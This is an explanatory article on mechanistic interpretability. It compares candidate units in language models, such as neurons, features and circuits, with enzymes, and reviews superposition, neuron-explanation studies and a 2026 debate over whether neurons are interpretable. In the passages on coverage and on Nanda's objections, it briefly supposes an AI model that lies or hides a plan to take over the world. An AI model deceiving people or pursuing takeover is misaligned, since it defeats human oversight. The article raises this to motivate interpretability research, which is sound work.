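# Finding an enzyme-level description of the computations inside large language models

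## What do enzymes give a biologist that atoms do not, and what would the counterpart be in a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers look for working parts inside the network and try to establish what each one does. Much of this research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Such a model learns the rules it follows through training, instead of having a programmer write them. Its developers choose an architecture, fill it with random numbers, and run an algorithm that adjusts those numbers over trillions of predictions, making the correct continuation slightly more likely each time. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, or parameters.

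When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can read them all and record every number the model computes while producing an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron. Yet the numbers do not explain how the model works, and they are little help in predicting how it will respond to a new prompt. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the situation to that of a gardener who has watered and weeded a tomato plant but still has no idea how the plant works.

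Biologists would be in the same position if they had only a list of the atoms in a cell. They explain cells with enzymes, receptors and other parts that are larger than atoms and smaller than the organism, and whose functions they can state, measure and change. A level of description is a choice of parts and relations with which to explain a system, and its unit is the part it treats as basic. Researchers have not agreed on a unit for language models that is comparable to the enzyme. A finer account of the network will not automatically supply one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that if interpretability delivers explanations as low-level as quantum mechanics, answers to questions that resemble those of chemistry or biology may not obviously follow from them.

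### The parts of a language model

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers have studied heavily, the vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens and each vector has 768 entries. That vector begins the residual stream, a running vector at each token position which every layer reads from and adds to. Nearly all current language models are transformers, that is, stacks of layers with the same design, and each layer updates the residual stream twice:

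stream = stream + output of the attention heads

stream = stream + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It scores each available position and converts the scores into proportions that sum to one. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own weights, mixes them in those proportions, and adds the result to the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, using fixed weights, and passes the sum through a simple function that damps negative values. The neuron then adds a second fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

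The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, 144 attention heads, 36,864 MLP neurons and about 124 million weights. After training, the weights stay the same for every prompt, while the activations, the numbers the network computes from the prompt, vary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. A weight determines how one activation affects a later one, so nobody can say what the weight is for without knowing what those two activations stand for.

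Trying out inputs will not settle the matter either. GPT-2 has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, and Olah notes that the space of inputs grows exponentially with its dimensions. People who reverse-engineer ordinary software avoid the same problem by dividing memory into variables that can be understood separately. Olah argues that a network's activations need an equivalent division.

### Two numbers in place of several thousand atoms

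An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. It is typically a folded chain of several thousand atoms with a pocket, called the active site, that fits the molecule it acts on, called the substrate. In 1913 Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten, working with an enzyme that splits table sugar, showed how to describe the speed of such a reaction without knowing how the enzyme is folded.

The textbook derivation, due to George Briggs and J. B. S. Haldane in 1925, is short. Free enzyme E and substrate S join to form a complex ES, with rate constant k1. The complex either falls apart again (k−1) or releases the finished product (kcat). Soon after the reaction starts, complexes form about as fast as they disappear, so that, with square brackets standing for concentrations,

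k1[E][S] = (k−1 + kcat)[ES]

Every enzyme molecule is either free or in a complex. Combining that fact with the equation gives the fraction of enzyme at work as [S]/(Km + [S]), where Km is shorthand for (k−1 + kcat)/k1. Multiplying by the speed the reaction would reach if all the enzyme were at work, Vmax, gives the Michaelis-Menten law:

v = Vmax[S]/(Km + [S])

A biochemist can measure both constants in a test tube by varying the amount of substrate and timing the reaction. When the substrate concentration equals Km, the rate is 50% of Vmax. At nine times Km, the rate is 90% of Vmax, and adding more substrate makes little difference.

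A drug that fits the same pocket without reacting is a competitive inhibitor. Its strength is measured by Ki, the concentration at which it would fill half of the pockets if no substrate were present. In the rate law, the drug multiplies Km by 1 + [I]/Ki, where [I] is the drug's concentration. At nine times Ki, the apparent Km is ten times as large. With the substrate still at the original Km, the rate falls from 50% of Vmax to 1/(10 + 1), or about 9%. The same formula predicts that a tenfold rise in substrate will bring the rate back to 50%, because substrate and drug compete for the same place. Fomepizole, a competitive inhibitor used to treat methanol poisoning, competes with methanol for alcohol dehydrogenase, the enzyme that begins converting methanol into its toxic products.

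Here we can predict the effect of a dose from three measured numbers, without tracking any atoms. A chemist who wants a drug that binds more tightly still has to look at the shape of the pocket, and the enzyme's three numbers don't help with that. The enzyme level is useful for questions, mostly about rates and doses, that we can answer without the atomic detail once someone has measured its net result.

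Receptors, the proteins through which cells detect hormones, neurotransmitters and many drugs, follow nearly the same equation. At equilibrium, a signalling molecule at concentration [L] occupies a fraction [L]/([L] + Kd) of its receptors, where Kd is the concentration that fills half of them. Some tissues respond fully with only a small share of their receptors occupied, so pharmacologists need at least one measurement besides occupancy to predict a tissue's response.

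### How biochemists found the level

Scientists discovered enzymes through experiments, not by deducing them from a catalogue of atoms. In the late nineteenth century, many chemists and biologists thought that fermentation required the whole living yeast cell. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground yeast with sand, pressed out the juice, and found that the cell-free juice still turned sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. This showed that part of the cell could carry out fermentation outside it. Buchner credited a single substance, which he named zymase, but over the next four decades biochemists found that zymase was about a dozen enzymes that act one after another.

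John Langley inferred the existence of receptors by elimination. In 1905 he showed that nicotine makes a muscle contract even after its nerve has degenerated, so the drug could not be acting on the nerve. Curare, a paralysing poison, blocked nicotine's effect, but the muscle still contracted when he stimulated it directly with electricity, so its contracting machinery was intact. Langley concluded that both drugs acted on something else in the muscle cell, which he called a "receptive substance". He knew what this substance did but not what molecule it was, and biochemists did not isolate the receptor until the 1970s.

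Biochemists learned sooner what enzymes are made of. In 1926 James Sumner crystallised urease, an enzyme from jack beans that breaks down urea, and found that the crystals were protein. Prominent chemists had believed that enzymes were not proteins, and some kept doubting him until John Northrop crystallised other enzymes in the 1930s.

George Beadle and Edward Tatum then tied enzymes to heredity. They irradiated the bread mould *Neurospora* with X-rays, raised some 2,000 strains on a rich medium, and looked for strains that could no longer grow on a minimal one. Their 1941 paper reported three, each of which grew again once it received a particular substance. For one strain that substance was vitamin B6, and breeding experiments on that strain indicated that the defect lay in a single gene. A change at one place in the hereditary material had disabled one chemical step. This became the "one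 gene, one enzyme" hypothesis, which linked each enzyme to a specific place in the hereditary material. Later work amended the hypothesis, because some enzymes consist of several chains from several genes.

By then, there were several different kinds of evidence for the same enzymes, from extracts that kept working, poisons with selective effects, crystals, and mutants. If an enzyme had been only a convenient way to fit rate curves, breeding experiments would not have detected it.

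### Where the enzyme level leaks

Many enzymes do more than the reaction they are named for. Carbonic anhydrase, which combines carbon dioxide with water, also splits certain esters, an unrelated class of compounds. Biochemists call such enzymes promiscuous. Others moonlight, meaning they have a second role that isn't catalysis. One form of aconitase works as a metabolic enzyme while the cell has plenty of iron. When iron runs short, it loses its iron-sulphur cluster, binds to RNA, and helps regulate how the cell takes up and stores iron.

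The Michaelis-Menten law fails for a large class of enzymes because of allostery, in which a molecule that binds at one site changes the protein's behaviour at another. Phosphofructokinase, which helps break down sugar, uses the energy-carrying molecule ATP as a substrate, but at high concentrations ATP also binds to a separate regulatory site and slows the enzyme. Its rate can therefore fall as ATP concentration rises, which the Michaelis-Menten law cannot reproduce with any values of Vmax and Km.

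A metabolic pathway need not have one slow step that sets its pace, and control is usually spread over several enzymes. Henrik Kacser and James Burns, and independently Reinhart Heinrich and Tom Rapoport, explained why in the early 1970s with metabolic control analysis. In this analysis, each enzyme has a control coefficient, which is the percentage by which the pathway's steady flow (its flux) changes when the amount of that enzyme rises by 1%. If the amount of every enzyme rises by 1%, every reaction runs 1% faster at the same concentrations, so the flux also rises by 1%. The coefficients must therefore add up to one, so they average 0.1 in a pathway of ten enzymes.

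This changes the expected effect of the drug in the earlier example, which left its enzyme running at about 18% of its former rate (9% of Vmax instead of 50%). In an idealised chain, where each step's rate is proportional to the concentrations around it, reducing an enzyme with a control coefficient of 0.1 to 18% of its activity lowers the flux through the whole chain by only about 31%. Halving the amount of that enzyme lowers the flux by about 9%. Kacser and Burns later gave a similar explanation for why people who carry one defective copy of an enzyme's gene are so often healthy. Adding enzyme can also fail to increase the flux. Schaaff, Heinisch and Zimmermann (1989) made yeast overproduce enzymes of the sugar-to-alcohol pathway several-fold and measured no increase in the rate of alcohol production.

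An enzyme's control coefficient depends on the other enzymes around it and shifts when they change. An experimenter with only test-tube measurements would predict the isolated reaction well but the cell's behavior badly. Biochemists could correct this without going back to atoms. They added a second function, a regulatory site or a coefficient, each of which can also be measured on enzymes. I think this is better evidence for the enzyme level of description than if every enzyme had catalyzed just one reaction.

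### Six tests for a counterpart

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) argues that researchers who look inside neural networks typically choose a level of abstraction arbitrarily, for instance because earlier studies used it, and do not examine the consequences of that choice. The six tests below are one way to make the choice explicit. The list is original to this reference and is based on what enzymes do for biologists.

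1. One job. Someone can say in a sentence what the unit does, and the sentence holds wherever the unit is active, including the weak and unremarkable cases. A part of a language model that responds strongly to mentions of Texas, and weakly to a hundred unrelated things, would pass on its best examples and fail on the rest.

2. Separate change. An experimenter can turn the unit up or down while leaving the others alone, and the size of the effect matches a prediction made in advance. The inhibitor calculation sets the standard. It gives a figure for each dose, where a weaker theory would say only that the drug slows the reaction.

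3. Composition. The behaviour of several units together follows from what each does and how they connect. The product of one enzyme is the substrate of the next, and control analysis supplies a rule for combining them. In a language model, the effect of changing two units at once should follow from the two separate effects and the connection between them.

4. Coverage. The units account for most of what the system does, and investigators can say how much they leave out. Monk and colleagues (2017) published a model of the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli* with 1,515 genes and 2,719 reactions. It covers about a third of the organism's genes, and it predicted which of them the bacterium needs for growth with an accuracy of about 93%.

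5. Recurrence. The same units turn up in other systems of the same kind. Yeast and human muscle break down sugar with largely the same series of enzymes, so a biochemist who has studied one already knows a good deal about the other.

6. Location in the weights. Investigators can point to the weights that produce the unit, as Beadle and Tatum could point to a gene, and altering those weights removes the unit and spares the others. Without this, a unit might be a pattern in the activations recorded on some set of texts, with no lasting mechanism behind it.

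Enzymes pass these tests only to a degree, so it would be unreasonable to hold a language model's parts to a stricter standard. Aconitase does badly on the first test, and any enzyme in a long pathway can seem to do badly on the second if the experimenter measures the whole cell instead of the reaction the enzyme catalyzes.

The tests also matter for different purposes. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) repeats a question from his earlier work: if every species had cells with a completely different set of organelles and proteins, would anyone study cells in general, or only those of a few important species? Without recurrence, he says, researchers could still study a handful of particularly important models, but they would have to hope that those models did not change every year. Poor coverage is a bigger problem for safety. Olah would like to support claims such as "a model will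 never lie", and he suggests, speculatively, that a complete set of features (properties the network represents internally) might make it possible to check all of a model's behaviour in some sense. An incomplete set could not support such a claim, because the undescribed part of the model might produce a lie.

### How far the comparison with living things goes

Interpretability researchers have compared networks with organisms at almost every scale. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) set out the study of circuits, which are sets of connected units that carry out a computation together, and introduced its claims through a comparison with early cell theory. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares features to cells, but warns against taking this too literally because cells are well defined and features are still a fuzzy notion. Olah's rough note *Analogies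 between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) tries comparisons with tissues, organs, genes and competing species, and he says he might not stand by its contents on further thought.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) draws an analogy close to the enzyme one. It compares a neural network to an organism, which has limited energy and space and whose functions are encoded in proteins that fit together into circuits. A network likewise has to manage a complex task with a limited number of parameters. The paper adds that cells and genes must once have looked just as incomprehensible to the pioneers of molecular biology. That is a fair reply to the claim that networks are hopeless to understand because they look messy, but it doesn't show that networks contain anything like a protein.

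The comparison is useful mainly as a guide to method. Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, told a podcast from the publisher O'Reilly that models are "almost grown", so his team looks for parts that become active in particular contexts and then switches them off to see whether the expected behaviour stops. He said this is how one would study a mouse, not how one would normally analyse a program. Naomi Saphra argues that researchers should study what happens during training, just as biologists need an organism's evolutionary history to understand it fully, Quanta Magazine (2025) reported. Olah's note compares neurons that respond to several unrelated things with pleiotropy, a phenomenon long known in genetics, in which one gene has several unrelated effects.

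The two sciences differ most in their access to evidence. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists the advantages of studying an artificial network. A neuroscientist records from a limited number of neurons, with noise, and loses them when the probe comes out or the animal dies. Someone studying a network can record every neuron on millions of inputs, repeat the recording exactly, and read or edit the strength of any connection. Colleagues elsewhere can work on an identical copy. In practice, outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights are published, while developers can also do it with their own unpublished models.

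Experimenters have exact access to a network, so they cannot blame a failed prediction on a noisy instrument or an unusual animal, as they might with a cell. The results are still not simple. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, but could change the model's information about it by editing somewhere else. In other cases, researchers switched off one part and the remaining parts took over its function.

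Yeast and humans share most of their sugar-burning enzymes because both inherited them from a common ancestor. Two language models that start from different random numbers have no common ancestor, although their training texts may overlap heavily. If the same units appear in both, the better parallel is convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins each evolved echolocation. Olah draws this parallel in his note and adds that finding the same circuit twice would be more like the same mutation arising twice independently. Requiring a circuit to recur in this way is far stricter than requiring hexokinase, the first enzyme in the pathway, to recur in species that inherited it.

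Some researchers would look to physics instead of biology. *Interpretability Through Two Lenses: Biology and Physics*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the biological style adds complexity, with millions of features and an astronomical number of possible circuits among them. It proposes something like thermodynamics, which describes a gas by its pressure and temperature and ignores the individual molecules. A commenter replied that a variable is valuable only if one can steer it easily and predictably, and that if a one-sentence rhyme can break a model's safeguards, an average over millions of parameters will not reveal it. This is a good objection when the concern is a specific failure, but it doesn't rule out using such averages to study training or scale. Biochemists have used thermodynamics alongside the study of enzymes for a century.

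Lastly, an enzyme has a natural boundary. Sumner could crystallise urease because it is a separate molecule. *Neural networks and the human body*, a blog post by an interpretability researcher who disclaims any knowledge of medicine, observes that membranes separate organs neatly and finds no such convenient division in networks. Networks are also densely connected. Every MLP neuron can read the whole residual stream, and every later layer can read what it adds, whereas Olah's note points out that the methods biologists use to find recurring patterns in gene networks mostly assume that each part connects to only a few others. A transformer does have clear divisions, into neurons and attention heads, but its designers chose them to make the network train well.

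## Can the network's own parts, its neurons and attention heads, serve as the units?

Neurons and attention heads are the obvious first candidates because every transformer already has them. They pass the sixth test because the weights that feed a neuron and the vector it adds to the residual stream sit in known rows and columns. An experimenter can also set one neuron to zero without changing the rest of its layer. Neurons are mathematically preferable to arbitrary mixtures of them because the activation function, which damps negative values, acts on each neuron separately. The network therefore computes each neuron's value, but generally not the sum of two neurons' values. It is much less clear whether a neuron or a head has a single role.

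*Zoom In* argued for studying neurons one by one, using InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. The paper made three claims, which it called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study just as rigorously. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The first claim allows for units other than neurons, but the paper reported that thousands of hours of study had typically found single neurons understandable.

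Their best example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own angle. Images generated to excite such a neuron as much as possible showed curves. The photographs and purpose-made drawings that excited it strongly contained curves at the expected angle. As an image was rotated, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle became active. The weights leading into the neuron from a simpler curve detector formed a small grid, with the large positive values arranged along a curve. Finally, the researchers set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the result closely mimicked the original neurons. As with the enzyme, several kinds of evidence agreed. The researchers conceded that a neuron might still respond, rarely or weakly, to something else.

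### A neuron for cats and cars

Other neurons looked much worse as units. One, labelled 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers considered whether these had something in common and decided they did not, because the images they generated to excite the neuron showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

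Polysemantic neurons fail the first test, which makes the third test harder. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret one without the others. A biochemist would have the same trouble if each enzyme in a pathway catalysed five reactions and experiments measured only the total.

*Zoom In* proposed that networks do this to represent more features than they have neurons. Under this hypothesis, which the paper called superposition, a network spreads each feature over several neurons, and the features overlap.

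### Five features in two dimensions

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this could work with a network small enough to check by hand. The network receives a list of feature values x, compresses it into fewer numbers, and tries to rebuild the original list:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the input, its transpose Wᵀ expands the result, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose five features are represented in two dimensions by arrows of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. The overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features two corners apart. Setting b to −0.309 cancels the overlap between neighbours.

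The table gives the five values just before ReLU, for three inputs in which the active features have the value 1.

| Active features | Feature 0 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.691 | 0 | −1.118 | −1.118 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.809 | −1.927 | −0.809 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.118 | 0.309 | −0.118 | −0.809 | −0.809 |

When only feature 0 is active, ReLU removes the negative values and leaves only feature 0, at 69% of its strength. (Arrows about 20% longer, with b adjusted to match, would restore the full value.) The network also recovers two neighbouring features when both are active. But when features 0 and 2 are active together, both disappear from the output and feature 1, which was not in the input, appears instead. This happens because arrows at 0° and 144° add up to an arrow at 72°, the direction of feature 1.

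Half of the ten possible pairs fail in this way, so the arrangement only makes sense if features rarely occur together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, a failing pair occurs in about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature. If each is active 20% of the time, a failing pair occurs in about 15% of those inputs, not counting larger groups that also fail.

This compromise emerges during training without anyone designing it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a network with 400 features and only 30 dimensions. When many features were active at once, the network gave 30 of them a dimension each and did not represent the rest. As features became rarer, it packed four into three dimensions, then three into two, then two into one, and later arranged them in pentagons and in shapes that hold eight features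 in three dimensions.

The pentagon shows that superposition is possible, but not that it is common in language models' neurons. The two compressed dimensions have no ReLU of their own, so rotating the whole pentagon would not change any output. In that respect they are more like the residual stream than like MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, and individual neurons in those networks did come to represent several features as the features became rarer. The main experiments used features that occurred independently, so the network had no related features to group together. When the researchers made features occur together, a network with too few dimensions to keep them separate sometimes merged them into one direction, which is closer to forming a general concept than to packing unrelated ones.

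Real language models show some evidence of packing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported that early layers represent compound words with overlapping combinations of neurons, and that each of these neurons also responds to other things. It found neurons in middle layers that seemed to respond to only one property of the text.

### Scoring a written explanation

A person can study a few hundred neurons closely, but a language model may have millions. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used another model, GPT-4, to study the neurons instead.

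1. GPT-4 receives passages in which the neuron is strongly active, with its activation marked at each token, and writes a short explanation, for instance that the neuron responds to legal terms.
2. GPT-4 then receives other passages and the explanation, without the activations, and estimates how active the neuron will be at each token.
3. The researchers compare the estimates with the real activations. The score is essentially their correlation, so a perfect explanation would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

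This method quantifies the first test, because an explanation scores well only if someone can predict the neuron's activity from it. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, only 5,203 (1.7%) had explanations that scored above 0.7, the level at which an explanation accounts for about half of the variation in activity. That count used a mixture of random passages and passages that activated the neuron strongly. With random passages alone, it dropped to 732, about 0.2%.

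A neuron may score low because it is polysemantic, because GPT-4 missed a simple explanation, or because GPT-4 found the right explanation but estimated the activations badly. Many researchers nevertheless took such results as a reason to give up on neurons. In the same year, an Anthropic team rated the neurons of a one-layer language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The team proposed replacing neurons with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a large learned dictionary.

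### Cammarata's rereading

Nick Cammarata co-authored both *Zoom In* and the GPT-2 XL study and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argued that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons and circuits are its legible building blocks, so researchers can study them directly without first training a second network to untangle them.

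He began with the cat-and-car neuron. Looking again at images he had seen hundreds of times, he asked what they might share, and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The new description explains more than "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table, but it does not obviously cover the furry legs on the original list. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a more modest claim than saying the neuron detects only V shapes. Experiments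 like those on curve detectors could help decide between the two claims by measuring how much of the response comes from V shapes drawn without fur or headlights, and how much from cats drawn without a V.

He attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new triggers during training, each growing out of an earlier one. One language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated triggers.

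Superposition and recursive generalization therefore make different predictions. If a network packs features together only because they rarely coincide, many other pairings would have worked almost as well, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from the pairing it ends up with. If neurons grow by generalizing, a researcher should be able to trace a chain between a neuron's meanings. Cammarata reports finding such chains everywhere he has looked. He also rejects the one circuit that *Zoom In* offered as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination to recover the car, and that he knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example.

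Cammarata also ran experiments on image models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had coarser neurons. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If unrelated meanings shared neurons because of a shortage of space, we would expect the smallest networks to mix meanings the most, but he did not find this.

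Anthropic had earlier evidence that architecture affects how interpretable neurons are. In 2022, its researchers changed the activation function in a language model's MLP neurons, and the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what the neuron does rose from 35% to 60%. They warned that the change might have made other features harder to find. The same caution applies to the retrained image models, because a layer of interpretable neurons may still carry information in combinations of neurons.

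### What 1.7% and 90% measure

Cammarata and his colleagues also returned to language models. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, much smaller than the uncertainty about what counts as one meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a newer Alibaba model, preliminary audits found that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. The researchers did not yet understand another 2–4%.

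A neuron pole is one end of a neuron's activation range, positive or negative. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation can be large only when it is positive. Qwen3 uses a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream. One sum, the gate, passes through a function that damps negative values, and the result is multiplied by the other sum. The second sum can be positive or negative, so the activation can be large in either direction. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream at the positive pole and subtracts it at the negative pole. The two poles can respond to different things, so a neuron with two functions may be describable as two poles with one function each.

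| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | All neurons of GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose written explanation scored above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles of Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | Roughly 90% |

The figures of 1.7% and 90% come from different models and count different things. More importantly, the first is a pass rate on a prediction test, while the second is based on a judgement about how many functions a unit has. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test if GPT-4 described it poorly or if its weak activations follow no simple rule. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in a review of the debate in his newsletter, thezvi, writing that the field had not seen a like-for-like jump. The two GPT-2 XL figures also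 differ in this way, although they describe the same network.

Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on thresholds, especially the cutoff below which he ignores weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates more weakly for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. His tools also assigned that neuron unrelated functions, when it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tools analyzed only the preceding text, so they did not pick this up. When he counts only strong activations and applies a looser test, whether the mixture of meanings is non-arbitrary, he gets closer to 97%, from relatively small samples. He regards any single score as a rough guide and thinks it matters more why meanings share a neuron.

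The unexplained remainder is large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2–4% of these poles remain unexplained, that is between 65,000 and 130,000.

### The objections and the companion paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata's method of asking what one thing a neuron might be detecting is risky because it encourages the reader to find a common thread, and an ingenious reader can find one in almost any list.

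Some of his cases answer this objection better than others. In one, a neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to the letters "pr", but also to web addresses in an encoded form and to some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali gave a similar result. Anyone can check a decoded address without deciding how broadly to define a concept, whereas the V shape case depends more on judgement.

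Nanda also worries that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a representation of socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody could rule out such combinations by labelling neurons one at a time. Cammarata replies, in effect, that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so understanding the whole network may be easier than finding only the parts relevant to deception. He calls the boldest version of this argument highly speculative. It would also require explanations of the connections, which neuron labels do not supply.

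Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees, one of whom suggested that people may remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. The praise is therefore weak evidence that neurons can serve as the units, and experiments that could have shown they can't are better evidence.

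A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November with such experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. The essay's audit used a different model, so these results do not directly confirm the 90% figure.

They first tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the mixture-of-experts neurons' activations to zero on each run through the network. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. This partly answers the complaint that describing a neuron by its "main job" ignores weak activity, because most of that activity apparently contributes little to the average prediction. But an average could hide serious damage on rare inputs, which are the ones that concern Nanda.

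Tigges and colleagues next changed how they defined a neuron's function. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, rather than asking whether the passages that excite it look alike. They then grouped the resulting patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others to the model's output. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and claim only that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions.

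AI agents also experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since even a vague description such as "American places" would separate the Colorado neuron's passages from most random ones. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is difficult to do with a description that merely fits old examples. These results are better evidence for neurons as units than the 90% figure, because the descriptions had to predict something. But they apply mainly to strong activations,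 so they do not yet meet the first test's requirement that a description also hold in weak and unremarkable cases.

### What a neuron adds, and circuits made of neurons

A neuron's role also depends on its effect, which is simpler than its triggers. Whatever activates an MLP neuron, it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled and sometimes reversed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this to revisit the case against using neurons as units in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

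One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, contributes the name "John" when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the triggers would call the neuron polysemantic, and an automated description of those triggers doesn't mention John. Yet the neuron has the same effect in both contexts, which is to make "John" more likely. It does this when its activation is negative, which subtracts its output vector. This is a good reason to describe neurons by their effects, much as biochemists name many enzymes after the reaction they catalyse. However, predicting when the neuron will act still requires a list of contexts, which may be long.

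Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. Control over a metabolic pathway is similarly spread across its enzymes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that the single neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

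Researchers at Transluce, an independent research lab, found that a circuit drawn in terms of neurons can be quite small. It would have to be enormous if the important features were spread thinly over thousands of neurons. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, which checks whether a model chooses the right verb form in phrases like "the keys to the cabinet are", a circuit of about a hundred MLP neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. The researchers also traced a task in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, which requires an intermediate step. Small groups of neurons represented particular steps, such as the one from city to state, and changing their activity changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier traced this task with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how learned features influence one another on a single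 prompt. The neuron version requires no second network, so researchers don't have to train one or worry about whether it reproduces the original faithfully.

These results go some way towards passing the composition test, but they concern behaviours with a clear right answer. We can also find a compact circuit of the parts that matter for one task without knowing whether each part has the same job in other tasks. A hundred neurons that suffice for verb agreement, for example, may each take part in many other behaviours.

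### Attention heads

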